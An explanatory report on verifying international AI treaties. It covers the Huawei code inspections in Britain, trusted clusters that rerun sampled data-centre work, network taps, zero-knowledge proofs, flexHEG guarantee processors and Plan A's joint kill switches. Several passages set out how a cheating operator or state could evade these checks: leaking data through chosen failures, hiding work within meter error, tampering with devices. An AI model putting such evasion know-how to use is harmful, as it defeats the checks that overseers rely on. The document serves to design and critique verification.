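At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei told the NCSC how it managed software components and presented evidence that staff followed the process. The NCSC then tested this by picking one component, OpenSSL, and having engineers search Huawei's live development database for it. They found that Huawei allowed an unmanageable number of versions, including some with known vulnerabilities. This is a good argument for letting inspectors of AI hardware choose on the spot what to check.

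The Board asked Huawei for a plan to repair the 4G base station by October 2018. The plan was inadequate, and so was Huawei's presentation four weeks later. Huawei then accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to transform its software engineering. The Board described this as a proposed budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified, and in 2020 the NCSC had still seen no credible plan.

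Huawei did correct individual faults. By the end of 2020 it had dealt with all the vulnerabilities the centre reported that year. Only a quarter of the circuit boards with the outdated operating system still needed work, although nearly another quarter were no longer counted because their supported life had ended. But some repairs created new problems. In 2019, while fixing critical flaws in its broadband equipment, Huawei added a command that could turn off other protective checks.

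### Why Britain removed Huawei from its 5G networks

The inspection findings alone did not lead Britain to exclude Huawei. On 28 January 2020, ten months after the harshest report, the government announced rules that still allowed operators to use suppliers it considered a heightened risk. One condition for using Huawei was that the centre continued its work.

In May 2020 the United States extended its export controls to more goods made abroad with American technology. This threatened Huawei's chip supply, because many of its chips came from factories that used American tools. Huawei had been on a US trade blacklist, the Entity List, since May 2019 and had already begun to replace American components. The centre had started to examine the redesigned products and expected to need more time and expertise to examine their hardware.

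The NCSC concluded that the new American rules would make it harder to provide sufficient assurance for some products. On 14 July 2020 the government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. IT World Canada reported that they could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020. The Oversight Board had no part in the decision.

The sanctions were therefore the immediate reason, at least officially. American officials had also raised concerns about Huawei, so diplomatic pressure may have contributed. The inspection findings help explain why a change of chips mattered. The Board could offer even limited assurance only because the centre understood the defects in existing equipment fairly well. New chips would make some of that knowledge obsolete, and without it, Huawei's record gave the NCSC little reason to trust the redesigned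 products.

The sanctions also delayed some of the centre's purchases of testing tools, because the centre was part of Huawei's subsidiary and so was itself on the Entity List. On 1 November 2020 the centre moved to a new company, still indirectly owned by Huawei, that was not on the list.

### Success or failure?

The inspection was arguably a success because inspectors found real defects, got many of them corrected and were open about the limits of their work. The Board agreed its reports unanimously, so even the Huawei members accepted the move to limited assurance. The NCSC saw the discovery of so many problems as a sign that the system was working. Without the centre, operators would have used the same equipment and known much less about its weaknesses.

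However, the Board became less confident as it learned more over years of access. It was most reassuring in 2016 and 2017, when the centre had not yet verified any product's binary and was only beginning to receive the full code. This suggests that the early reports overstated what the inspections could establish, and that a favourable report from any future AI inspectorate should state exactly what the inspectors were able to check.

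The inspections also could not settle whether Huawei's equipment contained backdoors. In its 2019 report, the Board said only that the NCSC did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects, but Huawei (2019) claimed the report had confirmed there were no backdoors. For most products, the centre could not confirm that the code it had read was the code the products ran. A deliberate flaw can also look like a careless one, and would be easier to hide among hundreds of ordinary mistakes.

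The evidence supports the more favourable view if the inspections were meant to manage risk from a supplier Britain had already chosen to use. The record is much less encouraging for a treaty between rivals, which would need positive evidence that nobody had tampered with a safeguard.

### Applying the experience to AI hardware

Huawei opened its code to inspection because it wanted to sell to British operators. Britain could stop buying if dissatisfied, and eventually did. A state that inspects chips in a rival's data centres has no such commercial leverage, so a treaty would have to specify what the chip's designer must hand over. It would also need a test of completeness, because inspectors who only read the files they receive may not notice that one is missing. Trying to rebuild the product is a good test, since the failure to match the binaries exposed the gaps in Huawei's deliveries.

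Reproducible builds could solve part of the problem with attestation. Each state could compile the agreed firmware and calculate the expected measurement itself instead of relying on NVIDIA's reference values. The engineers in Britain accepted differences between binaries if they could explain them, but any difference would change an attestation measurement. The two states would therefore need to compile identical binaries, or examine the manufacturer's binary together and agree to use its measurement. Neither method would verify the chip's circuits, which a laboratory would still have to compare with the design.

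Frequent product changes may be the hardest problem. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for only four operators. If a treaty covered three models of AI chip and each received four firmware updates a year, inspectors would have to verify 12 builds annually, whereas the British centre had verified eight in total by the end of its ninth year. A well-organised manufacturer would make this much easier than Huawei did, because the comparison could be automatic. The parties could also put the safeguard's firmware in a small, separate module that rarely changed, though they would still need a quick way to approve urgent security fixes.

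Changes to the hardware would take longer to check. If a new export control or a supply shortage forced a manufacturer to replace a component, inspectors might have to repeat much of their work. A treaty could require notice of such changes and bar the new chips from declared sites until both sides had examined them. The wait would be expensive for a data-centre operator that wanted the latest chips, and a state that controlled the supply of a component could use the rule to delay its rival.

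## A small data centre that both sides have verified

Inspectors who verify a chip's circuits and firmware have to start again whenever the manufacturer changes either. They could check the chip's computations instead. The operator of a large data centre declares which computations it has run, the inspecting party picks some at random, and a small computer that both sides trust reruns them. If the results match, the operator described those computations truthfully, even if its chips contain circuits that nobody has examined.

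The small computer is a trusted cluster, a group of machines that both sides have vetted and physically secured. Baker and colleagues include trusted clusters among the tools in their RAND paper. In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues proposed much the same thing, a mutually verified data centre, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Their scheme would put single-purpose recording hardware into ordinary data centres, and the mutually verified data centre would process secret data without disclosing it. They judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after a few years of serious effort.

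This arrangement requires less of the parties than any other way of sharing computing. Each party keeps its main data centres on its own premises, and they share only the equipment that checks those data centres. Cankaya (2026) sets out a detailed design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, and invites criticism of it. Nobody has built the whole system.

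### From record to verdict

In Cankaya's design, a check would run as follows:

1. A network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable, copies everything that enters or leaves a group of AI chips. It then computes hashes of the data. A hash is a short number that changes if anyone changes the data, like a firmware measurement in attestation.
2. The inspecting party receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the data and lists what each stretch of it contains.
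3. Later, the inspecting party picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching data to the trusted cluster, which recomputes the hashes to confirm that these are the original data.
4. The cluster runs the declared computation again and compares the results.
5. The cluster releases an answer in a format that both sides agreed beforehand, such as a pass for the chosen hashes, and nothing else.

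The operator has to commit to its record before it learns which parts the inspectors will choose. It cannot replace the record afterwards, because the hash would no longer match. Missing data count as a failure. The inspecting party never receives the data themselves, so the cluster works much like the information barriers that laboratories designed for inspecting nuclear warheads.

### Computers that neither side could prepare

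A rigged cluster would approve false claims or leak secrets, so the parties need chips that neither of them could have altered in advance. They could buy used chips from unconnected owners in several countries, or chips made before anyone proposed the agreement. They could then randomly choose which chips to install and which to dismantle, though this would not protect them from a backdoor the manufacturer had put in every copy.

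Older chips have an advantage because a manufacturer could hardly have designed a backdoor years ago to defeat a check that did not yet exist. Laboratories can also examine older chips more easily, but AI chips old enough for the published imaging methods date from about a decade ago and may have too little memory for a large model. Their slowness matters much less, because the cluster repeats only a small part of the work and no customer is waiting for the answer.

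Cankaya recommends putting at least three small clusters side by side rather than looking for a chip that both rivals can trust. The inspected party, the inspecting party and a third party would each provide one, with different hardware, software and suppliers. All three would receive the same data, and a result would leave the room only if their outputs matched. The inspecting party would rely on its own cluster to catch a false claim, while the inspected party would use its own to check that its rival's cluster sent out only the agreed result. Both would still have to trust the parts that link the clusters, such as glass splitters that copy a beam of light and one-way data connections. These parts contain no chips that could hide a Trojan, and either side can inspect them.

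Each party could even use fast AI chips that it does not trust. A very simple device would send such a chip the inputs but hold back the result that the operator declared. A rigged chip would then have to do the calculation, because it could not copy the declared result.

Both sides would need to watch the clusters throughout construction and operation. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of who enters and what they touch, with sensors for suspicious radio signals and sound, and treats seals as only an extra precaution. The guarded area could be as small as three racks, which makes very strict security affordable.

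Security would have to be very strict, because the inspecting party's machine would handle the other side's secrets. Even if every cable were secure, that machine could block the release of a result by deliberately giving a wrong answer. By choosing whether to do so, it could leak one bit of information per check, so 256 checks could leak a 256-bit cryptographic key. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree on the number of failures above which they will investigate.

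### Recording the large site's work

An inspector cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it, so verification depends on the recording devices. Both sides have reason to distrust them. The devices copy customers' data and perhaps whole models, so the operator will worry that they send out more than hashes, while the inspecting party will worry that they don't record everything.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), proposes taps on every wire between a cluster and the outside world, with processors that check one another. Cankaya's later overview explains how the two sides could verify such a tap's output. A glass splitter gives both sides the same output, and the operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic. The tap sends no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden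 message. The operator's equipment also converts the light signal into electricity and back, which removes any message hidden in the light itself. A copy of the converted signal returns to the tap so the inspecting party can confirm the operator changed nothing.

Even a perfect tap misses traffic that the operator sends through another cable. Inspectors would have to check the wiring when the taps were installed and monitor it afterwards. They could dismantle some randomly chosen taps, as they would with other instruments.

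Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps can go at the edge of a data centre or inside it, and that operators can add them to existing equipment. A tap could cover a group of a few hundred chips that answer users' requests, because most of the heavy traffic stays within the group. Training spreads one computation over many more chips, so the parties would have to place taps around a much larger group or on the internal links, which carry far more data.

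Baker and colleagues consider power meters and other sensors as a separate method. The cluster would establish how much computing the declared work required, and the meters would show whether the site's total power use matched. But if the comparison had an error of 5 per cent, a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000. Baker and colleagues list estimating a computation's expected efficiency and power use as an open problem. The meters also need vetting, since one that read 5 per cent too low would let the site hide just as much.

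Inspectors could also test the chips' memory by filling it with random numbers, which would overwrite anything hidden there, and then asking for some of the numbers back. A server can read its own memory in about 70 to 200 billionths of a second, while fetching the numbers from another server takes at least five times as long. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can reliably detect this difference. Filling the memory of a group of chips would also interrupt the chips' work for tens of minutes, or for hours if inspectors included the storage drives.

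### Running the work again

To repeat a model's answer, the cluster needs the model as well as the question. A model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up about 400 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. It would fit on a single drive and may be the most valuable thing its owner has. Cankaya would therefore place the clusters inside the operator's data centre, so that confidential data would not leave the site even in encrypted form. A shared cluster elsewhere would need an encrypted copy of that data, which the rival could record in transit and keep while waiting for a chance to steal the key.

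For a training run, the operator would save the model at regular intervals. The cluster would start from one saved version and apply the declared data and code, to test whether this produces the next saved version. Baker and colleagues warn that someone could design data or code to deceive such partial checks, and they consider detecting this another open problem.

The same computation, done honestly, does not always give identical results, because computers round numbers as they go. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the answer to 1,000, adds the second 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips do sums like these billions of times, and different models of chip may add the numbers in a different order.

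The operator can remove the ambiguity by recording what determines the order: the type of chip, the exact model, the software, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. According to Cankaya, only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment when a model is answering users. With this record, another type of computer can imitate the original arithmetic. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small model with about four billion parameters, using software he had not yet optimised for speed.

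One commenter on Cankaya's draft objected that exact repetition would force operators to freeze or constantly recheck all their software, and that serious work would move to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that common software for running models already gives repeatable results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for answering users but not for training, where each step depends on the one before. Cankaya also thinks it makes sense to start with the checks on answers and audit finished models until checks on training are ready.

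### How much work to repeat

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and the cluster repeats 0.1 per cent of their work. If its own chips are just as fast, it needs

100,000 chips × 0.001 = 100 chips

to keep up. If the cluster's chips were only a third as fast, it would need 300. If three parties each repeated every sample, they would need 900 between them, still less than 1 per cent of the number at the large site.

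The sampling rule for dismantled chips also applies to misreported work. Suppose the operator reports its work in chip-hours, each being what one chip does in an hour. The site performs 2.4 million a day, and the cluster repeats 2,400 of them:

| Share of work misreported | Equivalent number of chips | Chance of finding some in a day | Chance in ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
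| 0.1% | 100 | 91% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 21% | 91% |

An operator that misreports its work has to avoid detection every day, so even a small daily chance of discovery adds up. Unlike the laboratory, the cluster destroys nothing, so it can keep sampling for as long as the agreement lasts.

The size of each sample matters too. In a training run, all 100,000 chips may work together on one step. If a step takes ten seconds, the site completes 8,640 steps a day, of which the cluster can repeat only about nine. If 1 per cent of the steps were false, the chance of finding a false one that day would be about 9 per cent. Over 100 days, the cluster would repeat more than 860 steps and almost certainly find a false one. Cankaya prefers to check the smallest possible units, such as a single pass of data through a model, so that inspectors can take many more samples with the same computing power.

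A mismatch does not prove that anyone cheated. If honest work failed the comparison once in every 10,000 checks, 2,400 checks a day would produce a false alarm about every four days. As with mistakes in the chip register, a cheat could hide among these alarms if inspectors routinely ignored them. Cankaya wants the parties to measure the normal error rate before they start and to agree on a series of further investigations. He has not yet specified them, and the commenter who raised the question of repeatability considers this the least developed part of the design.

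### What the cluster cannot check

The cluster removes the need to trust every chip in the large data centre. A chip whose meter undercounts does little harm if nobody relies on the meter. This helps considerably, because no published method can verify a whole modern AI chip. But the cluster would not reassure an owner who suspected a foreign manufacturer of spying, because a backdoor could still expose the owner's data or shut the chip down.

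The inspecting party still has to know that the recording devices work and that nothing bypasses them. Results could leave by radio or through the power cables, for example. Cankaya thinks limiting such leaks to less than a kilobit per second is far more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, an operator would need about a century to smuggle out a 400-gigabyte model, but could send nearly two million words of plain text a day. The limit would therefore prevent anyone from stealing or secretly transferring a large model, but not from using declared chips to answer secret questions. Someone could also carry results out on a drive, so the entrances would need guards.

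The other gap is undeclared sites, which have no taps. A commenter pointed out that Cankaya's system fails if a government and its companies can build data centres without the inspectors knowing. Cankaya agreed and left the problem outside his design. Large-scale training across several declared sites would also be awkward to monitor, because the links between them carry huge amounts of data. He suggests that inspectors monitor these links at random, without letting the operator know which one they are recording.

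### What engineers have built

The field is young. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties, which about 40 people attended. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on the broader problem of obtaining evidence about AI systems without full access to them, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). In August 2026, Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) still described the people working on the technology as a small group of engineers.

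*Network Traffic Hashing*, by the company Amodo Design, reports experiments on whether a recording device can keep up with a network link that carries 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second. An ordinary server with a 32-core processor could hash the traffic at full speed when the packets contained 1,500 bytes or more. It could not keep up with the smallest packets, of which the link can carry about 595 million per second. A specialised network processor from NVIDIA reached only about 162 gigabits per second because it had to move all the data in and out of memory.

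The hashes must also be long enough that two different packets are unlikely to share one. At the highest packet rate, the first such match would occur on average after about nine seconds with 64-bit hashes and after over 1,200 years with 128-bit hashes. Longer hashes need more storage, though. With one 128-bit hash per 1,500-byte packet, a busy link would generate about 45 terabytes of hashes a day. Hashing packets in groups, as Cankaya proposes, would reduce this.

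Amodo's approach needs roughly one server for every link. If 100,000 chips worked in groups of 300 and each group had one link to the outside, the site would need about 330 recording servers. With eight AI chips per server, it would already have 12,500 servers. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent of the equipment it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. The recording might meet even the 1 per cent target, since an ordinary server costs far less than one full of AI chips. But a group may need several links, and the operator and the inspecting party may each insist on a separate recording device.

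The test also does not solve the problem of trust. It used a commercial processor and network card, which are complicated enough to conceal a Trojan. Amodo plans to try a simpler programmable chip. The two fastest families of hashing methods also require a secret key. In Cankaya's design, the operator has to recompute the hashes, so it would need the key, but it might then be able to construct two sets of data with the same hash. BLAKE3, the method that Amodo tested without a key, reached full speed only with packets of 9,000 bytes. Big data centres often use packets of that size, but a cheat could choose smaller ones.

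Cryptography may eventually replace part of what the cluster does. A zero-knowledge proof is a piece of data that shows a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Anthropic, a US developer of AI models, has worked with universities and the company StarkWare on FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular model produced a particular answer. The operator first makes a cryptographic commitment to the model, which fixes its parameters without disclosing them. Anyone can then check the proofs on an ordinary computer, and neither side has to trust the other's chips.

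Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives its performance on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Preparation, once per model | About 39 minutes |
| Speed on one H100 | About 110 tokens (short pieces of text) per second |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | About 19 megabytes |
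| Time to check that proof | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Extra computing per chip, compared with running the model normally | About 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load |

A company could not afford to prove every answer at 72 times the normal cost, but inspectors need only a sample. At the published speed, one H100 could produce about 9,300 proofs of this length a day. If inspectors chose that many answers at random and all the proofs were valid, they could be 95 per cent confident that the operator had misreported no more than about 0.03 per cent of its answers. An older system that Cankaya discusses took 803 seconds per proof on a much smaller model, or about 108 proofs a day per chip.

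FlashProve covers a model's answers but not its training. It also cannot show that the operator declared every answer or that its chips did no other work, so the taps and sensors would still be needed. The developers have formally proved that the protocol is sound, but they do not promise that the paper, the proof and the working code match exactly, so someone has to compare them by hand.

### Where to put it

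Each country could host a cluster that checked only that country's data centres. The secrets inside would belong to the host, so if it seized the cluster, it would gain some foreign equipment but none of its rival's models. The inspecting country would have to leave its machines on the host's territory for years, and the host could cut off the electricity or expel the guards. The inspectors would notice at once, and they would still have the earlier hashes. If they returned, they could check or replace the cluster, then demand the data behind those hashes. But they could not recover the traffic from any period when the taps were switched off.

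Harack and colleagues list a neutral site as one of the political options. Neither side's police could enter it, and the two sides would need to build and guard only one facility. However, both would have to send copies of their models there, so a single break-in could expose them all. They would also depend on the host state to respect any legal immunity it had granted. For two rivals, a cluster in each country therefore seems safer. A neutral site makes more sense for a treaty with many members, some of which would have too few chips to justify their own cluster.

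An embassy could also house a cluster, since 100 H100s and their servers need only about 130 kilowatts, as much as 120 American homes. If the United States checked Chinese data centres from its embassy in Beijing, Chinese officials could not legally enter to interfere with the machines. But they also could not check what left the building, and China would have to deliver its models there. A cluster in the Chinese embassy in Washington would reverse the problem, because American inspectors would need China's permission to reach their own equipment. In either case, the two countries would need a jointly guarded room inside the embassy, and the country that runs the embassy would have to give up some of its usual right to keep others out.

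## Large shared data centres under joint control

A trusted cluster lets two rivals share a few racks of checking equipment while each keeps full control of its main data centres. More ambitious proposals would limit that control by requiring a set number of parties to consent to specified actions, such as starting or halting chips. Under this joint control, a government could own a building full of AI chips but be unable to run them without its rival's agreement.

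The flexHEG reports of 2025 and the AI Futures Project's Plan A of July 2026 propose ways for rivals to jointly control what chips may do without sharing a building. Each party would hold a cryptographic key, and the chips would accept only commands with the required signatures. Most of the chips could stay on national territory.

### A second processor beside each chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first of three flexHEG reports, describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip, its memory and a small "guarantee processor". All data and instructions going to or from the chip pass through this processor. It can encrypt the data and sign statements about the chip's work, so an operator could prove that a training run had stayed below an agreed size without revealing the model.

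The processor could also enforce rules. If a treaty banned training runs above a certain size unless the model had passed a safety test, the processor could stop the chip at the limit and let it continue only once the model passed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second report, adds that the processor needs a reliable clock for rules that depend on time, and has to withstand an attacker who has already broken through the enclosure. Engineers could put the processor next to fragile parts such as tamper sensors, making it harder to reach without setting one off.

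Rival governments would have to trust the device itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests several ways to build that trust. Experts from many countries could review an existing open-source design. But reviewers can miss a deliberately planted weakness, so engineers from rival states might prefer to design a new device together and justify every choice to one another.

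If the states cannot work together at all, each device could contain two guarantee processors, one from each bloc. Both would process the same data, and the device would lock if their answers differed. A backdoor in one would be of little use unless the other had it too. The part that compares the answers would also need protection, which might mean placing one enclosure inside another, each from a different bloc. Aarne and Petrie think it would be acceptable for the extra cost to rise from, say, 5 per cent to 10 per cent.

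### Who signs the rules

In the basic version, the factory loads each guarantee processor with the public keys of a few approvers, probably major states or groups of states. The processor accepts new rules only if all the approvers have signed them. Each set of rules expires, perhaps after three months, and a device locks if its rules expire before it receives new ones. This forces owners to install updates, but it would also let any one approver threaten to shut down every device in the world by refusing to sign the next set. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the existing rules.

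Choosing how many signatures an extension should require is difficult. If one is enough, an approver could publicly agree to stricter rules, then secretly extend the old ones and keep using them in some of its data centres. If an extension needs a majority and there are three approvers, two of them can coerce the third. One possible remedy, though nobody has yet worked out the details, is to keep each approver's signing key inside a separate guarantee processor that numbers every signature and cannot sign two conflicting sets of rules.

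Voting is the main alternative. If a change of rules needs k of n votes, opponents can block it when they hold at least

n − k + 1

votes. With ten votes and a threshold of seven, three opponents lose because the other seven can proceed without them, while four can block. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few.) A major state would probably demand enough votes to block a change on its own, since the others might otherwise write rules that slowed down the type of chip it used. The result would be much the same as giving a few approvers a veto each.

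These vetoes let the approver least worried about a new danger decide how soon the rules respond to it. A state might also find a way to break the devices on its own chips and then refuse to sign the repair, leaving it the only country free of the rules. Aarne and Petrie work out joint control in detail, but partly for this reason they think an agreement would probably be more stable if the chips only reported on their work and nobody could control anyone else's. If one side caught the other cheating, it could then abandon its own limits at once.

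### Inspections and a shared project

The parties would still need inspectors because, at least at first, Aarne and Petrie would not trust the enclosure to withstand someone with unrestricted access to it. They want an international register of devices, data centres, chip factories and some of the machines in those factories, with random visits to each. A device could log when it was switched off, and its owner would have to explain any gap, because someone might have used the time to tamper with it. The parties would also have to register powerful AI chips that lacked the device, and could retrofit some of them.

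Inspectors would also watch production and send about one finished device in 1,000 for thorough testing. The chance of this sample including an altered device would be about 63 per cent if someone had altered 1,000 devices, but only 0.1 per cent if they had altered one. This is a serious weakness because, as Aarne and Petrie warn, an attacker may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model. They also propose assigning devices to customers at random, so that someone cheating at the factory could not choose which data centre received an altered device.

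Aarne and Petrie come closest to a shared data centre with the idea of a single international project for all leading AI development, which would stop any state from pulling far ahead. The project would have little need for flexHEG, because its members would not be hiding their work from one another. The devices would help to check that nobody was running a rival project elsewhere, and would let each member use the finished models without being able to copy them. Aarne and Petrie admit that this would require a lot from governments, though they think it could grow out of looser arrangements for sharing models. They do not specify that the project would be on neutral ground.

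### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI computing. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) from 2030 to 2040.

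The blogger Scott Alexander describes the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. He wrote some of the scenario's text and has recommended grants to groups developing the verification technology, so he is a sympathetic guide. The main steps are:

1. The two governments tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers. Both send inspectors to the factories.
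2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centres use. The project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent.
3. The chips go to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which the other side's auditors may inspect. The auditors make sure that monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has compromised it. This equipment would take one to two years to get ready.
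4. Eventually, cryptographic software lets either government halt the chips at any time. Until it is ready, they could use cruder kill switches.

Other countries would later join as observers with little or no vote. In return they would receive a share of the wealth, data centres on their territory and access to the models.

If a country had five million chips, the missing 1.5 per cent would come to 75,000. The project calculates that a government using its hidden chips to develop military AI would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason the plan is meant to finish its work within a decade or two.

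A collapse of the agreement could be worse than never having had one. Both countries would by then have many more chips, so the race would restart at a higher speed, a danger that Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes. Companies would also have published new algorithms that the agreement forbade them to use. The essay points out that a government that broke the agreement could adopt these almost at once.

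Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can destroy the computing power that the other has built since the agreement. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, each side would either control kill switches for the other's computing power or have the other's data centres placed in third countries, where it could destroy them without starting a war. The idea resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the theory of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) that states will deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt.

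The scenario's authors think it will probably not happen. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that they individually give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published the interview with Kokotajlo, give a range of 5 to 20 per cent. Friedman adds that the scenario's authors see a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

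### Three rules for control

FlexHEG and Plan A could work with several rules about who must agree. The table compares three, assuming that the devices work and the parties keep their keys outside the building.

| Rule | Who can block | Who can lose a vote | If the host seizes the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two parties can halt | Either party, by sending a command | Nobody can overrule a halt, so a party that wants to continue loses | The chips keep running if the host blocks the command |
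| Both parties must consent to run | Either party, by not renewing its consent | Nobody can force a renewal, so a party that wants to continue loses | The chips stop when the current permission expires |
| Two of three must consent, the host state included | Any two together | Any one party, though the host can still cut the power | The host needs one ally to keep the chips running |

While communications work, either party can stop the chips, whether the rule lets each party halt them or requires both to keep consenting to their use. If the host cuts the cables, a halt command cannot reach the chips, but chips that need consent still stop when their current permission expires. Requiring consent is therefore much safer against a seizure, provided each permission lasts only a short time.

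Suppose a host seizes 100,000 H100s just after both parties have renewed their consent. Since 16 H100s would take two years to reach the limit on training runs in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, the seized chips would need

2 years × 16 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 2.8 hours

If permission lasted three months, the host could complete more than 700 runs of that size before the chips stopped, compared with eight if it lasted a day. Hourly permission would stop the chips before even the first run finished, but the whole site would also shut down whenever it lost contact with either capital for an hour.

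Under a two-of-three rule, no party could stop the site on its own, whether out of spite or by mistake. But the host would cast the deciding vote whenever the rivals disagreed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay criticising Plan A, expresses doubt that the United States or China would give other countries that power. If the host depended on one of them for chips or military protection, it might always vote with that country, and the other's key would have little effect.

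Aarne and Petrie also consider a much weaker rule, under which a chip keeps running as long as any one of several major states issues it a permit. This would protect smaller countries from a single hostile power, but it could not restrain the major states, because each could issue permits for its own chips.

### What a seizure would give the host

If the host state sent its police into a shared data centre, it would gain the building, the machines and control of the electricity, but not the other parties' keys. Whether it gained the models would depend on how well the devices protected them.

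The host could stop the data centre's work by cutting off its electricity, even if the United States and China outvoted it. They could build their own generators, but these would also be on the host's territory, where it could shut them down. Without a key to the locked chips, however, the host could not keep them running for long.

The machines are harder to protect because the host would have unlimited time with them. With 100,000 H100s, worth around $3 billion, the host could also ruin many chips while learning how to open the rest. Enclosures that disable the chips when someone tampers with them would slow the host down, but even a failed attack could then leave the chips' owners with a heavy loss, because the disabled chips would no longer work.

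A model's weights (its parameters) need separate protection, because a halt command stops the chips but does not affect copies that someone has already made. FlexHEG devices could keep the weights encrypted whenever they were outside an approved enclosure, so a seized drive would be unreadable. But the host could decrypt the weights by breaking into just one enclosure that held the key. The parties could have each device erase this key when its permission expired, and keep a backup of the model elsewhere. A halt would then protect the weights too, unless the host had already opened a device.

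Putting the site in a neutral country prevents none of this, because its immunity would still depend on the host state's promise. Plan A would place data centres in third countries to make them easier to destroy if the agreement fails, which is almost the opposite of giving them a neutral refuge. A country that accepted one would be agreeing to host a site that might be attacked.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

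Critics said that Plan A's tracking and monitoring would create a global surveillance state. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the rules for chips resemble American rules for addictive medicines. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, as drug factories and pharmacies already do. He guesses that chip prices would rise by a few per cent. Phones and laptops would need no licence. By Plan A's estimate, training one leading model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, and nobody could assemble that many in secret.

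Alexander concedes that the plan would reduce freedom somewhat. It bans the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the world began to make far more consumer devices, governments might also have to tax them or require them to use chips that could not train AI.

His comparison works well for the chips but less well for the data they process. A register of drug sales does not record what patients tell their doctors, whereas equipment that monitors a data centre could copy people's questions to an AI. Plan A would let some services keep no record of these questions, within limits that *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* sets out. Worldwide, computing equal to 100,000 H100s could offer full privacy and 100 million could offer partial privacy, while up to 100 billion would offer none. At those limits, about one millionth of the computing would be fully private.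 The critic also points out that each government could punish the other for breaking the limits on AI, but nothing in the plan would make either respect its own citizens' privacy.

One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work with far more private use and without the ban on open-weight models. He also argued that surveillance would be a greater danger if a few companies won an unregulated race. Alexander adds that some monitoring already exists, citing a debate among OpenAI staff over whether to tell the police about a user's conversations. These are fair points about the alternatives, but they do not provide the protection that the plan lacks.

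Technical measures can provide some protection. A trusted cluster can work with hashes, so inspectors never receive the text of a conversation. FlexHEG users would know what they were proving and could refuse an unlawful demand. Aarne and Petrie also propose putting the devices only in specialised AI chips and guaranteeing that small computations could always run. They compare this guarantee to a bill of rights, but expect it to be very difficult to build into early versions. None of these measures would stop a government from ordering a company on its own territory to hand over its users' data.

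Joint control would also give two governments great power over everyone else's computing. Plan A tries to offset this by making companies publish their research, so that others with enough chips can build similar models. According to Alexander, the project expects about ten companies in three to six countries to have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power by 2035. Alexander is less confident than the project, because a less idealistic government could adopt the plan's ban on open-weight models but drop the duty to publish.

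### False halts

A government with the power to halt chips could use it as a weapon. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that China might come out ahead after a mutual shutdown if its economy depended less on AI than America's did. Either side might also fear that the other's leader would trigger a shutdown during an unrelated crisis. No instrument can show that an AI project has become dangerous in the way that radar can show that nuclear missiles are coming, so experts would be left to argue about whether a halt was justified.

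The critic also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling such arguments. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators do not, so the two countries' leaders bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree to a ban. One of the scenario's authors answered that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better idea, but that open research and the threat of destruction would still be better than no agreement. That may be true for the world as a whole, but it does little to reassure a government that has to put its economy within its rival's reach.

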